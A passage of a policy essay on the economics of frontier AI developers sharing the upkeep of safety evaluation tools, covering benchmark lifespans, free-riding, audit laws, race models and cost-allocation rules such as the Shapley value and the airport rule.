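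Much of this is assumption. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate δ for any benchmark, and they list the way item difficulty changes over time among the questions that still need research. Their labour-market data come from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. They generally earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. But the data cover only one platform and don't measure what a test item costs or how quickly that cost rises as AI models improve. micro1 also has a commercial interest in the idea that expert judgement is scarce.

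Difficulty may not fit on a single scale. METR found that GPT-5 had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be informative. A team that wants 100 useful tasks may need to write many more and try them on current models first.

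Independent evidence suggests that replacement costs are rising. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, at about $100,000. It estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If testers keep timing people on the same number of tasks, and task length has to keep pace with the models' time horizon, the cost of timing doubles each time that horizon doubles. METR already uses experts' time estimates for some tasks, which is cheaper but less accurate.

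AI could reduce these costs, though so far it has been more useful for finding faults in tests than for writing new ones. OpenAI used AI agents in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro and thinks such faults are now much easier to detect. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

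### How long a test suite lasts

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

This rate makes it possible to estimate the service life of a suite, which is a collection of tests that people run together. If D is the doubling time and G is how many times longer the models' horizon can become before the suite stops being useful, then

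service life = D × log₂G

Suppose a suite stays useful until horizons have grown eightfold. That takes three doublings of 3.6 months each, so the suite lasts 10.8 months. If it cost $6 million, its owner pays about $0.56 million for each month of use, compared with about $0.17 million if it lasted three years.

The doubling time is the more certain of the two inputs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of up to 10% would keep the suite's life between 9.7 and 11.9 months. The horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty makes it harder to decide how difficult new tasks should be, but an error that was the same for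 every model wouldn't change the suite's life. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

The pace may also change. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated early in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year and so shows no slowdown. At the pre-2024 pace, the same suite would have lasted nearly two years and cost about $0.26 million a month.

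Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart exaggerates progress on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted. This doesn't affect the estimate for a suite like METR's, which goes out of date when models can solve its own tasks, however well they do on other work. But it suggests that tests of messier work might last longer. Such tests are also harder to score, so a developer might pay more to grade them and less to replace them.

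The factor of eight is an illustration, and a real suite could cover a wider or narrower range. METR added longer tasks in early 2026, but by May it was warning that they were already too short. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months. The estimate of 10.8 months is within the range of these cases, but the cases are too few and too different to average.

A suite can also lose much of its useful life before anyone uses it. Suppose it takes six months to build. Horizons grow about threefold in that time, so a suite that matches today's models will have less than five months left when it is ready. The builders have to write tasks about three times as long as current models can complete, without a capable enough model to check them on. They also have to start on the next suite while the current one still works.

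### When replacement costs more than repair

Once tests need replacing every year, new items cost far more than repairs. At the 2025 rate, maintaining the whole Inspect Evals library would have cost the equivalent of roughly $490,000 a year. Timing people on one set of 50 long tasks could cost twice that. Developers that shared only software maintenance would therefore share the smaller part of the cost of keeping their tests useful.

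The distinction between acquisition and upkeep also becomes less clear. It works well for a tool that a developer buys once and uses for years, but a developer that replaces its test items every 10.8 months could call the new ones either upkeep of an old test or the purchase of a new one. A reasonable rule is to count them as upkeep if they use the same format and scoring and measure the same ability, so that new scores can be compared with old ones. METR's longer tasks of early 2026 would qualify, because METR kept its method and enlarged the suite. A move from programming tasks to tests of scientific judgement would be a new acquisition.

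Developers would need to specify in their agreement whether "maintenance" includes writing new test items. Otherwise, one member may expect a new suite every year while another expects only bug fixes. The right to leave with one's own tools also protects a member much less when tests go out of date quickly, because its copy of the tests would soon be of little use.

### Contracts for tests that age quickly

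The simplest answer is a short contract, perhaps lasting as long as a single suite. Nobody has to predict what tests will look like in three years, and a member whose needs change can leave when the suite goes out of date. But the members would have to negotiate almost every year, and each new suite would need funding before the old contract ended. A 10.8-month contract that began with six months of building would leave less than half its term for using the tests.

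A rolling renewal fund avoids this gap. Members pay a steady amount at regular intervals, and a team uses it to replace a few tasks at a time. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, the fund pays for the δB that the benchmark loses in each period. If the $6 million suite has 120 tasks, each costs $50,000, and a team that replaces them evenly over 10.8 months needs about 11 new tasks a month. The old tasks that remain in use let the team compare each month's scores with the previous month's.

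The price of a new task is unlikely to stay at $50,000. If it grew in proportion to the models' horizon, it would double every 3.6 months, and after 10.8 months the same payment would buy an eighth as many tasks. A fund with fixed contributions would gradually stop keeping the suite up to date, perhaps without its members noticing. The members could agree to raise contributions as costs rise, or decide in advance when to switch to a cheaper method, such as using experts' estimates instead of timing people.

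Developers could also share only the framework and leave each company to buy its own tests. Frameworks go out of date much more slowly than tests. Inspect is older than SWE-bench Verified, and AISI was still updating Inspect months after OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark. A framework can run whatever tests replace the old ones, so a contract of several years makes sense, and the developers need not agree on what to test. The savings would be modest because each company would still pay for its own tests, which are the most expensive part.

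Whichever of these they choose, the members need rules for retiring tests, or they may keep paying to maintain one that is no longer informative. They could retire a test when the best models pass a certain score, when an audit finds too many broken items, or when models can recite the answers in a check like OpenAI's. METR's 16-hour warning is a partial version of this, since METR considers only part of the scale unreliable and leaves the rest in use. A saturated test may still be useful for weaker models or for checking that equipment works, so retiring it might only mean that the group stops funding it.

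It would be better to write the rules for retiring test items before anybody sees the scores. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company can influence a benchmark by deciding when to retire items on which it does badly. Every developer sharing a suite would have an incentive to do this, because each would be judging its own models with it. An independent person could apply the rules. Esposito and Zhang also recommend that benchmark organisations publish how they decide when to retire saturated items, even if they keep the items themselves secret.

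The most practical arrangement is probably a contract of several years for the framework, a separate fund for renewing tests, which members can join or leave each year, and written rules for retiring both the framework and the tests. A developer that disliked the group's choice of tests could then leave the fund and still share the cost of the framework.

### The case for pooling tests

When tests go out of date quickly, agreements are harder to write, but duplicated work also wastes more money. If three developers each build a similar $6 million suite when one would do, they spend $12 million more than necessary. That is about $0.33 million a month if the suites last three years, and $1.11 million a month if they last 10.8 months. Pooling could therefore save more than three times as much per month with the shorter-lived suites, because developers have to replace them more often.

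Esposito and Zhang make a similar argument about companies that deploy AI. Each company pays for its own reviewers and monitoring because public benchmarks are inadequate, and little of what one learns helps the next. They call the total cost enormous but don't estimate it. They also argue that experts are scarce, which is another reason to pool resources. If very few people can write the hardest items, three developers hiring separately may drive up the same experts' fees, and a joint team would need fewer of them.

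Three separate suites are unlikely to contain all the same mistakes, so a fault in one might show up as a disagreement with the others. A shared suite would also be in more hands, and a leak would spoil it for everyone at once, which could shorten its life. But each of the three developers would pay $2 million for the shared suite instead of $6 million for its own, so sharing would save money as long as the suite stayed useful for more than 3.6 months, a third of the life of a private one. Slow negotiations could use up much of that margin, since a group that takes several months to approve each new suite would pay for tests that are already half out of date.

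## Why developers pay and why they let others pay

Sharing upkeep can save a group of developers money without giving any one of them a reason to pay. A developer that can use a tool without contributing will probably let others pay for it. How serious this problem is depends mainly on whether a tool's owners can keep other developers from using it.

### Public, club and private goods

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who don't pay. Private goods, such as bread, are both. Public goods, whose theory Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, are neither. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which are excludable but not rival, such as a swimming pool that members share and close to everybody else. Common goods are rival but not excludable. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the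 example of ocean fish stocks in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, since every catch leaves fewer fish but nobody can fence them off.

Blomquist and colleagues consider whether AI safety as a whole is a global public good. They argue that markets may supply too little of it, because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit. Individual safety tools vary more in how far they are public goods.

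| Infrastructure | Can the owner keep others out? | Does one user leave less for others? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source framework, such as Inspect | No | No | Public good |
| Classifier that anyone can download | No | No | Public good |
| Framework that a group keeps to itself | Yes | No | Club good |
| Threat-reporting channel among members | Yes | No | Club good |
| Secret test items that a group shares | Yes | Slightly, since each holder may leak them | Club good |
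| Published test items | No | Yes, if developers train on them | Common good |
| Reserved computing and testers' hours | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Buchanan's theory also addresses how many members a club should have. Each new member lowers the others' bills but adds to the crowding, which for secret tests means a higher risk of a leak. Suppose a test suite costs $6 million and is worth $6 million to each member. Each member has a 5% chance of leaking it, and a leak makes it worthless. A fifth member cuts each existing member's bill by $0.3 million but raises the risk of a leak from 18.5% to 22.6%, an added expected loss of about $0.24 million each. A sixth would save each of them only $0.2 million and add an expected loss of $0.23 million, so this club should stop at five.

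Publishing a tool's code under an open licence turns a club good into a public good. This attracts outside help, as it has for Inspect, but the owner gives up the simplest way to make users pay. The owner can't withdraw a published version but can still withhold later updates. Such software soon breaks without repairs, so a group could publish a framework as a public good and charge for prompt fixes and support, which would be a club good. Publishing secret test items has a worse effect, because they become a common good that any developer can spoil.

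### The free-rider calculation

Suppose five developers use the same open-source framework. Its upkeep costs $10 million a year and is worth $4 million a year to each of them, or $20 million altogether. If the benefits are proportional to spending, each dollar of upkeep is worth 40 cents to each developer. A developer that pays a dollar therefore loses 60 cents, whatever the others do, while its four rivals gain $1.60 between them. So none of the five pays, and together they forgo a net benefit of $10 million a year.

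An informal agreement to split the cost would be unstable. If all five developers pay $2 million, each is $2 million better off. If one stops paying, spending on upkeep falls to $8 million and the benefit to each developer falls to $3.2 million. The developer that stopped paying keeps the full $3.2 million, which is $1.2 million more than its net gain when it contributed. The other four are each $0.8 million worse off than when all five paid.

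The calculation changes if the framework works only when somebody spends the full $10 million on upkeep. If four developers have each promised $2 million on condition that the fifth does too, the fifth would lose its whole $4 million benefit by refusing. Developers can create this situation deliberately with a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed. But three developers could also cover the bill by themselves, each paying $3.33 million for a $4 million benefit, while the other two got the same benefit free. Every developer would rather be one of those two, so negotiations could stall while each waits for the others to sign.

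Developers also face this choice every year, which lets them punish free riding. If they all permanently stop paying once anybody defects, a defector gains $3.2 million once instead of $2 million every year. Contributing is then the better choice for any developer that values a dollar next year at more than 37.5 cents today. Most companies easily meet that condition. But the others must be able to see who has paid, and must be willing to let a framework they use go unmaintained. The threat also does little to deter a developer that expects to drop the tool soon or to be far ahead of its rivals.

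None of this is necessary with a club good, because a developer that refuses to pay saves $2 million but loses a $4 million benefit.

### When one developer pays for everyone

Now suppose one of the five developers gains $12 million from the framework, perhaps because it tests many more models. Each dollar it spends returns $1.20, so it pays the whole $10 million and comes out $2 million ahead, with 43% of the total benefit. The other four pay nothing and gain $4 million each.

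Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this reasoning to explain why the United States paid so much of NATO's costs. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that share their defence. Each would buy some defence if it were alone. Once allied, Big Atlantis still wants as much as before, which is more than Little Atlantis would have bought, so Little Atlantis buys none. In a less extreme version, where free defence also makes each country feel richer, the smaller ally pays something, but less than its share of the benefit.

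The larger member also buys too little for the group. The best amount of a collective good is the one at which

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N = c

where each v is what one more unit is worth to a member and c is what that unit costs. A member acting alone stops as soon as its own v has fallen to c. Suppose the first dollar of upkeep is worth $1.80 to the large developer, and this value drops by 10 cents with each $1 million spent. It stops at $8 million. The other four value every dollar a third as much, so at that point another dollar would still bring the group $2.33 of benefit. The five would do best to spend $13.7 million.

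Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what it is worth to each member. Here the large developer would pay 43 cents of every extra dollar and each of the others 14 cents, and all five would then want to keep spending until the total reached $13.7 million. This rule covers only the additional spending, so it doesn't determine how to divide the rest of the bill.

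NATO's figures for 1964 fit the theory moderately well. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members listed, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and its defence share was 0.49. Portugal was the clearest exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, at 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal used troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, which was a national purpose. Private benefits like this give members a reason to spend more. Similarly, a developer's engineers may work on a common framework because they learn the code and can fix the faults that trouble them most.

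With Inspect, AISI is like the large member of an alliance. As long as it pays for the framework, developers have little reason to offer money, and AISI could not very credibly threaten to stop because its own evaluations depend on Inspect. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that small allies usually have the stronger bargaining position for this reason.

Frontier developers, unlike allies, compete with each other. An alliance normally welcomes new members, but a company benefits when a competitor fails, as Olson and Zeckhauser point out. The large developer in the example makes $2 million by paying for everyone, while its rivals gain $16 million. A private version would also cost it $10 million and return $12 million, so it is better off keeping the framework to itself if its rivals' gains harm it at all. The other four could then form a club, pay $2.5 million each and still profit. Two teams would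 do the same $10 million of work, so competition can lead developers to duplicate work even where one of them could afford to pay for all.

### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

In 2014, websites around the world used OpenSSL, open-source software that encrypts internet traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the project had been collecting about $2,000 a year. On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the code. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) lists a lack of resources among the possible causes.

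Seventeen days later, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected projects. According to MacSurfer, thirteen companies had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for at least three years, for a total of $3.9 million. Five more had joined by the end of May, bringing the total to $5.4 million. OpenSSL received enough to hire two full-time developers, according to domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014). The Linux Foundation (2014) also announced support for two other projects and an outside security audit of OpenSSL.

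These companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Facebook, so they could have afforded to pay earlier. Heartbleed showed them the damage neglect could do, and the foundation then asked them all to contribute at about the same time. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, told reporters that most agreed before he had finished asking, and that they should have done it three years earlier. This suggests that free riding among large companies is sometimes easier to overcome than the 40-cent calculation implies, if somebody organises the payments and the sum is small.

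The fund solved only part of the problem, because OpenSSL remained a public good and every other company that used it still paid nothing. The pledges also followed a disaster and ran for only three years, so they are weak evidence that companies would pay before an accident or keep paying once they had stopped worrying about it. Still, four of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in 2025 (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, formerly Facebook) had already paid together to maintain software that each of them used separately.

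### Savings and a shared reputation

The most obvious reason to pay is to avoid duplicating work. The three developers that shared routine maintenance in the earlier example saved $1.8 million a year between them. But to make a direct deal, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), developers have to find assets that fit together, agree on intellectual property, draft a contract without revealing secrets, and check that both sides comply. Kapelko assumes that the costs of doing this usually exceed the gain, but doesn't measure them. Costs of $2 million, for example, would exceed the three developers' first year of savings. Developers have a more basic reason not to pay for an open-source tool, since each saves most by using it for free.

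Developers may also pay because an accident at one company could damage them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of the American nuclear power industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a public and regulatory backlash hurt every operator. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

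Part of INPO's strength comes from insurance. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. Operators therefore have to join the common safety effort to get a private good, the insurance. Trout proposes something similar for AI. If the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, and they did so through a mutual insurer, they would all have to help fund its safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in this conclusion, but compulsory membership does solve the free-rider problem, much as taxes do for governments.

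The objection to relying on reputation is that the industry's reputation is itself a public good, so a careless developer keeps everything it saves by cutting corners but bears only part of the damage. Customers can also switch AI models much more easily than they can switch the reactor that supplies their electricity, so a careful developer might even gain business from a rival's accident. Trout notes that no comparable AI accident has happened, so the nuclear industry's experience is only an analogy. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke an operator's licence.

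### Common tests and standards

A developer that reports good safety results on its own private test may have trouble convincing anyone. If its rivals use the same test, outsiders can compare the results, and the rivals have a reason to expose any manipulation. Trout argues that business customers struggle to judge the risks of complex AI systems, which should make credible evidence valuable to them. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes some risk evaluations among the areas where competitors could gain by cooperating, and compares this with Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the document as individuals and didn't commit their employers to spending anything.

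Joint funding can also make a test less credible, because developers would be paying for a test used to judge them and would share an interest in keeping it easy. Song and colleagues want test resources kept secure and maintained over time because developers might otherwise game them. Independent control over the questions and scoring would help, but a developer may be less willing to pay for something it can't influence.

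That influence is itself a reason to pay. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, their published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers that maintain the tests everyone uses would presumably have a large say in that consensus. OpenAI has shown an interest in shaping common rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a de facto national standard.

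Lobbying may cost less and bring the same influence, though. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes the effort to create a de facto standard partly to industry lobbyists, who didn't need a shared test suite for it. Developers that pay to influence standards may also favour tests that suit their own models, and smaller companies would have to accept the result. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that a NATO member that gets the policy it wants values the alliance more and contributes more, while the members that gave way contribute less. A group of developers could lose members in the same way.

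### Audit laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have created legal demand for some of this work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws follow the same core template, with similar definitions and thresholds. All three require developers to publish safety frameworks. Akerman observes that California and New York did not yet have a clear way to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

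From 2028, Illinois will require any frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It assesses the company's internal controls and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a subtitle that covers independent verification, so federal law could extend the demand for audits.

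Companies have also accepted audits voluntarily. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, which sets no penalties, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

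Audits make common tools more useful, because an auditor who knows one framework can inspect several developers without learning a new system each time. Suppose this raises the value of upkeep from $4 million to $7 million for each of the five developers. Each dollar spent on upkeep would still return only 70 cents to the developer who pays it, so no developer would pay alone. But two developers could now cover the $10 million bill together and profit, where it previously took three, and a smaller group is easier to organise.

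None of the three laws requires developers to share anything, however. The Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, and the company can use private tests for that. The audit is a private good that each developer has to buy. Illinois also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so a testing company owned by several developers probably couldn't audit them. The developers could own a body that maintains the tools and hire auditors elsewhere, provided the auditors were free to reject the tools.

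### Safety tools in a race

Gan's model applies the free-rider problem to the speed of AI development. Three developers each choose what share of their computing to devote to making models more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. Slowing down gives safety research more time but lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize.

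Gan calculates how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. For a developer in the race, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%. One reason for the gap is that each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, much as each of the five framework users received only a fifth of the benefit it paid for. The larger reason is the prize, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

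In the main scenario, the racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Many of these numbers are assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted κ so that the developers would choose to race at that speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 4%, and the prize accounts for less of the difference.

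Better safety tools reduce the danger in this model, but developers respond by going faster. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, speeding up cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. If safety research instead becomes 25% less productive, developers race as fast as they can and the risk rises to 89%.

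So if shared upkeep makes safety research more productive, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit remains. Repairing a test framework would surely have a much smaller effect than a 25% improvement in all safety research. The developers in Gan's model also can't change how much they spend on safety, whereas a real developer might move what it saves on upkeep into capability research.

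Gan finds that open source would slow the race down to the coordinated pace, because nobody can get ahead if every developer publishes its capability discoveries at once. This result doesn't support open-sourcing safety tools, since publishing a test framework doesn't change any developer's lead.

### Whether savings speed up the race

Kapelko is more worried about cooperation itself. In Kapelko's model, developers become more valuable over time and deploy their most advanced system when its value crosses a threshold. Competition can make them deploy even when the expected damage outweighs the gain. Two developers that cooperate save money or gain useful knowledge, which raises their value and brings deployment closer. That leaves less time for safety research. The chance of a safe deployment is

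1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time available for safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes progress. Cooperation makes τ shorter.

Kapelko proposes an intermediary that would arrange deals between developers and charge a fee equal to the extra damage each deal is likely to cause. Economists call such a charge Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. The fee is

r* = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

where D is the damage from an unsafe deployment, k is the factor by which the deal multiplies the developers' value, and μ is how fast that value grows anyway. The last term, 2(k − 1)/μ, is the time by which the deal brings deployment forward. The intermediary would spend the money on safety research, which raises λ. Developers would join because the fee is lower than the cost of negotiating directly, and the intermediary could exclude any that went around it. Kapelko proves that the danger of a premature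 deployment driven by competition then disappears in finite time, but only if the research doesn't also make models much more capable. Beyond a certain degree of overlap, no amount of money is enough.

Kapelko considers deals involving computing, data and discoveries about model design, all of which help developers build stronger models. Sharing the upkeep of safety tools saves much less. Suppose two developers worth $500 billion each save $0.6 million a year, and investors value that saving at $12 million. Each company's value rises by 0.0024%. If that value was already growing by 30% a year, Kapelko's formula brings deployment forward by less than an hour and a half. The chance of safety depends on the speed of safety research (λ) multiplied by the time left for it (τ). If there are five years left, better-maintained tools would have to speed up the research by only about 0.003% to make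 up for the lost time.

Saving time in testing matters more than saving money. If safety tests are holding up a release and a shared framework shortens them by a week, the model may come out a week earlier. Safety research would then have to progress about 0.4% faster to compensate, or about 2% faster if only a year were left. Developers may well value a quicker release more than the savings on upkeep, so the benefit that makes them most willing to pay could also be the most dangerous one.

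The overlap with capability research is harder to avoid. Developers can train models on the same kinds of automatically scored tasks they use to test them, and can use the same sandboxes for both. A team that repairs coding tasks and sandboxes for five developers might therefore help all five build stronger models. Threat-reporting channels and classifiers that block dangerous requests have much less use in training. Kapelko proposes that the intermediary measure how closely each project's results correlate with general capability and refuse to fund projects where the correlation exceeds a set limit. Developers sharing upkeep could apply the same test to each tool. They could also forbid members to train on the shared tasks, but they would need a way to check what each member does inside its own systems.

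## Ways to divide the bill

Developers that agree to share upkeep still have to decide how much each will pay. A rule that looks fair can still charge one developer more than that developer would spend alone, which gives it a reason to leave.

Suppose developers A, B and C own test systems of different sizes. The table shows what it would cost to maintain each possible group's systems. All amounts in this example are in millions of dollars a year.

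| Group | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|
| A alone | 6 |
| B alone | 4 |
| C alone | 2 |
| A and B | 7 |
| A and C | 6.5 |
| B and C | 5 |
| All three | 8 |

Separately the three would spend 12, so sharing saves them 4.

### Equal shares, revenue and use

If the developers split the bill equally, each pays 2.67. C would pay only 2 on its own, so it leaves. A and B then pay 7 between them, and the three together spend 9 instead of 8.

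The developers could instead pay in proportion to revenue. If A, B and C have revenues in the ratio 10:9:1, they pay 4, 3.6 and 0.4. Each pays less than it would alone, but A and B together pay 7.6 and could maintain their two systems for 7. They would do better without C, because including it raises the total cost from 7 to 8 and C pays only 0.4.

The core is the set of divisions under which no member or group would pay less by leaving. If xᵢ is the share of member i and c(S) is what a group S would pay by itself, the shares must add up to the total bill, and for every group

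sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≤ c(S)

In the example, B and C can manage without A for 5, so A has to pay at least 3 of the 8. By the same reasoning, B has to pay at least 1.5 and C at least 1. C can't pay more than 2. Every division within these limits is in the core. The core therefore rules out bad divisions but still leaves many others, and A's bill could be anywhere from 3 to 5.5.

Dividing the bill by use works better in this example. If the developers run tests in the ratio 6, 4 and 2, they pay 4, 2.67 and 1.33, and no group gains by leaving. But this result depends on the numbers, because use happens to be in the same ratio as what each developer would pay alone. If A ran ten of every twelve tests, it would owe 6.67 and could save money by leaving.

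In an example from *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982), three imaginary towns build a joint water supply for $10.6 million. The largest town could supply itself for $6.5 million, but it would pay $7.07 million if the towns divided the cost by population and $7.42 million if they divided it by water use. Young and colleagues still see an advantage in simple measures, because people are less likely to dispute a population figure than an estimate of benefits. They conclude that no method is best in every case.

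Sometimes the core is empty. In another of their examples, seven users save 63 by cooperating, and any five of them could save 48 by themselves. However the seven divide the 63, some group of five gets at most 45 and would save more by leaving. Developers in that position would need a contract that makes leaving expensive.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value charges each member the average cost it adds over all the orders in which the members could join. For A, the six orders are:

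| Order of joining | Already there when A joins | Cost A adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Nobody | 6 |
| A, C, B | Nobody | 6 |
| B, A, C | B | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| C, A, B | C | 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 |
| B, C, A | B and C | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| C, B, A | B and C | 8 − 5 = 3 |

These add up to 25.5, and a sixth of that is 4.25. The same calculation gives 2.5 for B and 1.25 for C. For n members, the general formula is

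φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

where φᵢ is member i's share, the sum covers every group S that includes i, and s is the number of members in that group. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which i arrives immediately after the rest of S.

The Shapley shares are in the core here, but that isn't always the case. According to *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014), they are always in the core if the cost of adding a member never rises as the group grows. The example fails this condition, since B adds 1 to the cost when it joins A but 1.5 when it joins A and C. If the joint bill were 8.5 instead of 8, the Shapley value would charge A and B 7.08 together, so they would leave and pay 7 on their own. They would also leave if the bill were divided by use.

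The nucleolus is a more cautious rule that maximizes the gain of whichever group benefits least from cooperation. Under it, the members pay 4, 2.5 and 1.5. The last column of this table shows the least that any member or pair saves by staying.

| Rule | A | B | C | Smallest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | −0.67 (C) |
| Revenue | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 (A and B) |
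| Use | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 (A and B) |
| Shapley value | 4.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 (A and B) |
| Nucleolus | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 (C; A and B) |

The nucleolus would still hold if the bill rose to 8.5. But Young and colleagues point out that it can lower one member's share when the total cost rises. They find the same fault in the usual American method for reservoirs, which charges each user the cost it adds and divides the rest in proportion to remaining benefit. A member whose share falls as costs rise has little reason to keep the maintenance team's budget down.

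The Shapley value and the nucleolus also require many cost estimates. Three developers would have to estimate seven costs, and the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in 2025 would have to estimate 63, most of them for groups that will never exist. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) explains that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of members. A computer would still finish almost instantly with six members, so the main difficulty is agreeing on the estimates.

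### The airport rule

The calculation is much easier when members' needs are nested, meaning that whatever serves the most demanding member also serves everybody else. The standard example is a runway, which has to be long enough for the largest aircraft and can then serve smaller ones at no extra cost. All the aircraft pay equally for the first stretch, and only those that need a longer runway pay for the next. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that this rule gives exactly the Shapley value.

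The rule also suits maintenance costs. Thomson describes ranchers who share the cost of maintaining an irrigation ditch. Each rancher pays towards the sections between the water source and their ranch, and Thomson says this rule is standard for such ditches.

Suppose the developers' bill of 8 now has three components. All three developers need basic tests, A and B also need environments for testing agents, and only A needs high-security tests.

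| Component | Cost | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent environments | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| High-security tests | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In this version, going alone would cost A 8, B 5 and C 3. Thomson shows that the airport rule is always in the core when needs are nested. The developers only have to agree on what each component costs and who uses it.

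The developers could still argue about what is fair. Thomson lists other rules based on equality. One makes the payments as equal as possible without giving anyone a reason to leave, so A pays 3 and B and C pay 2.5 each. Another gives each developer the same saving, so A pays 5.33, B 2.33 and C 0.33. Both sets of payments are also in the core, but C pays more than seven times as much under the first rule as under the second.

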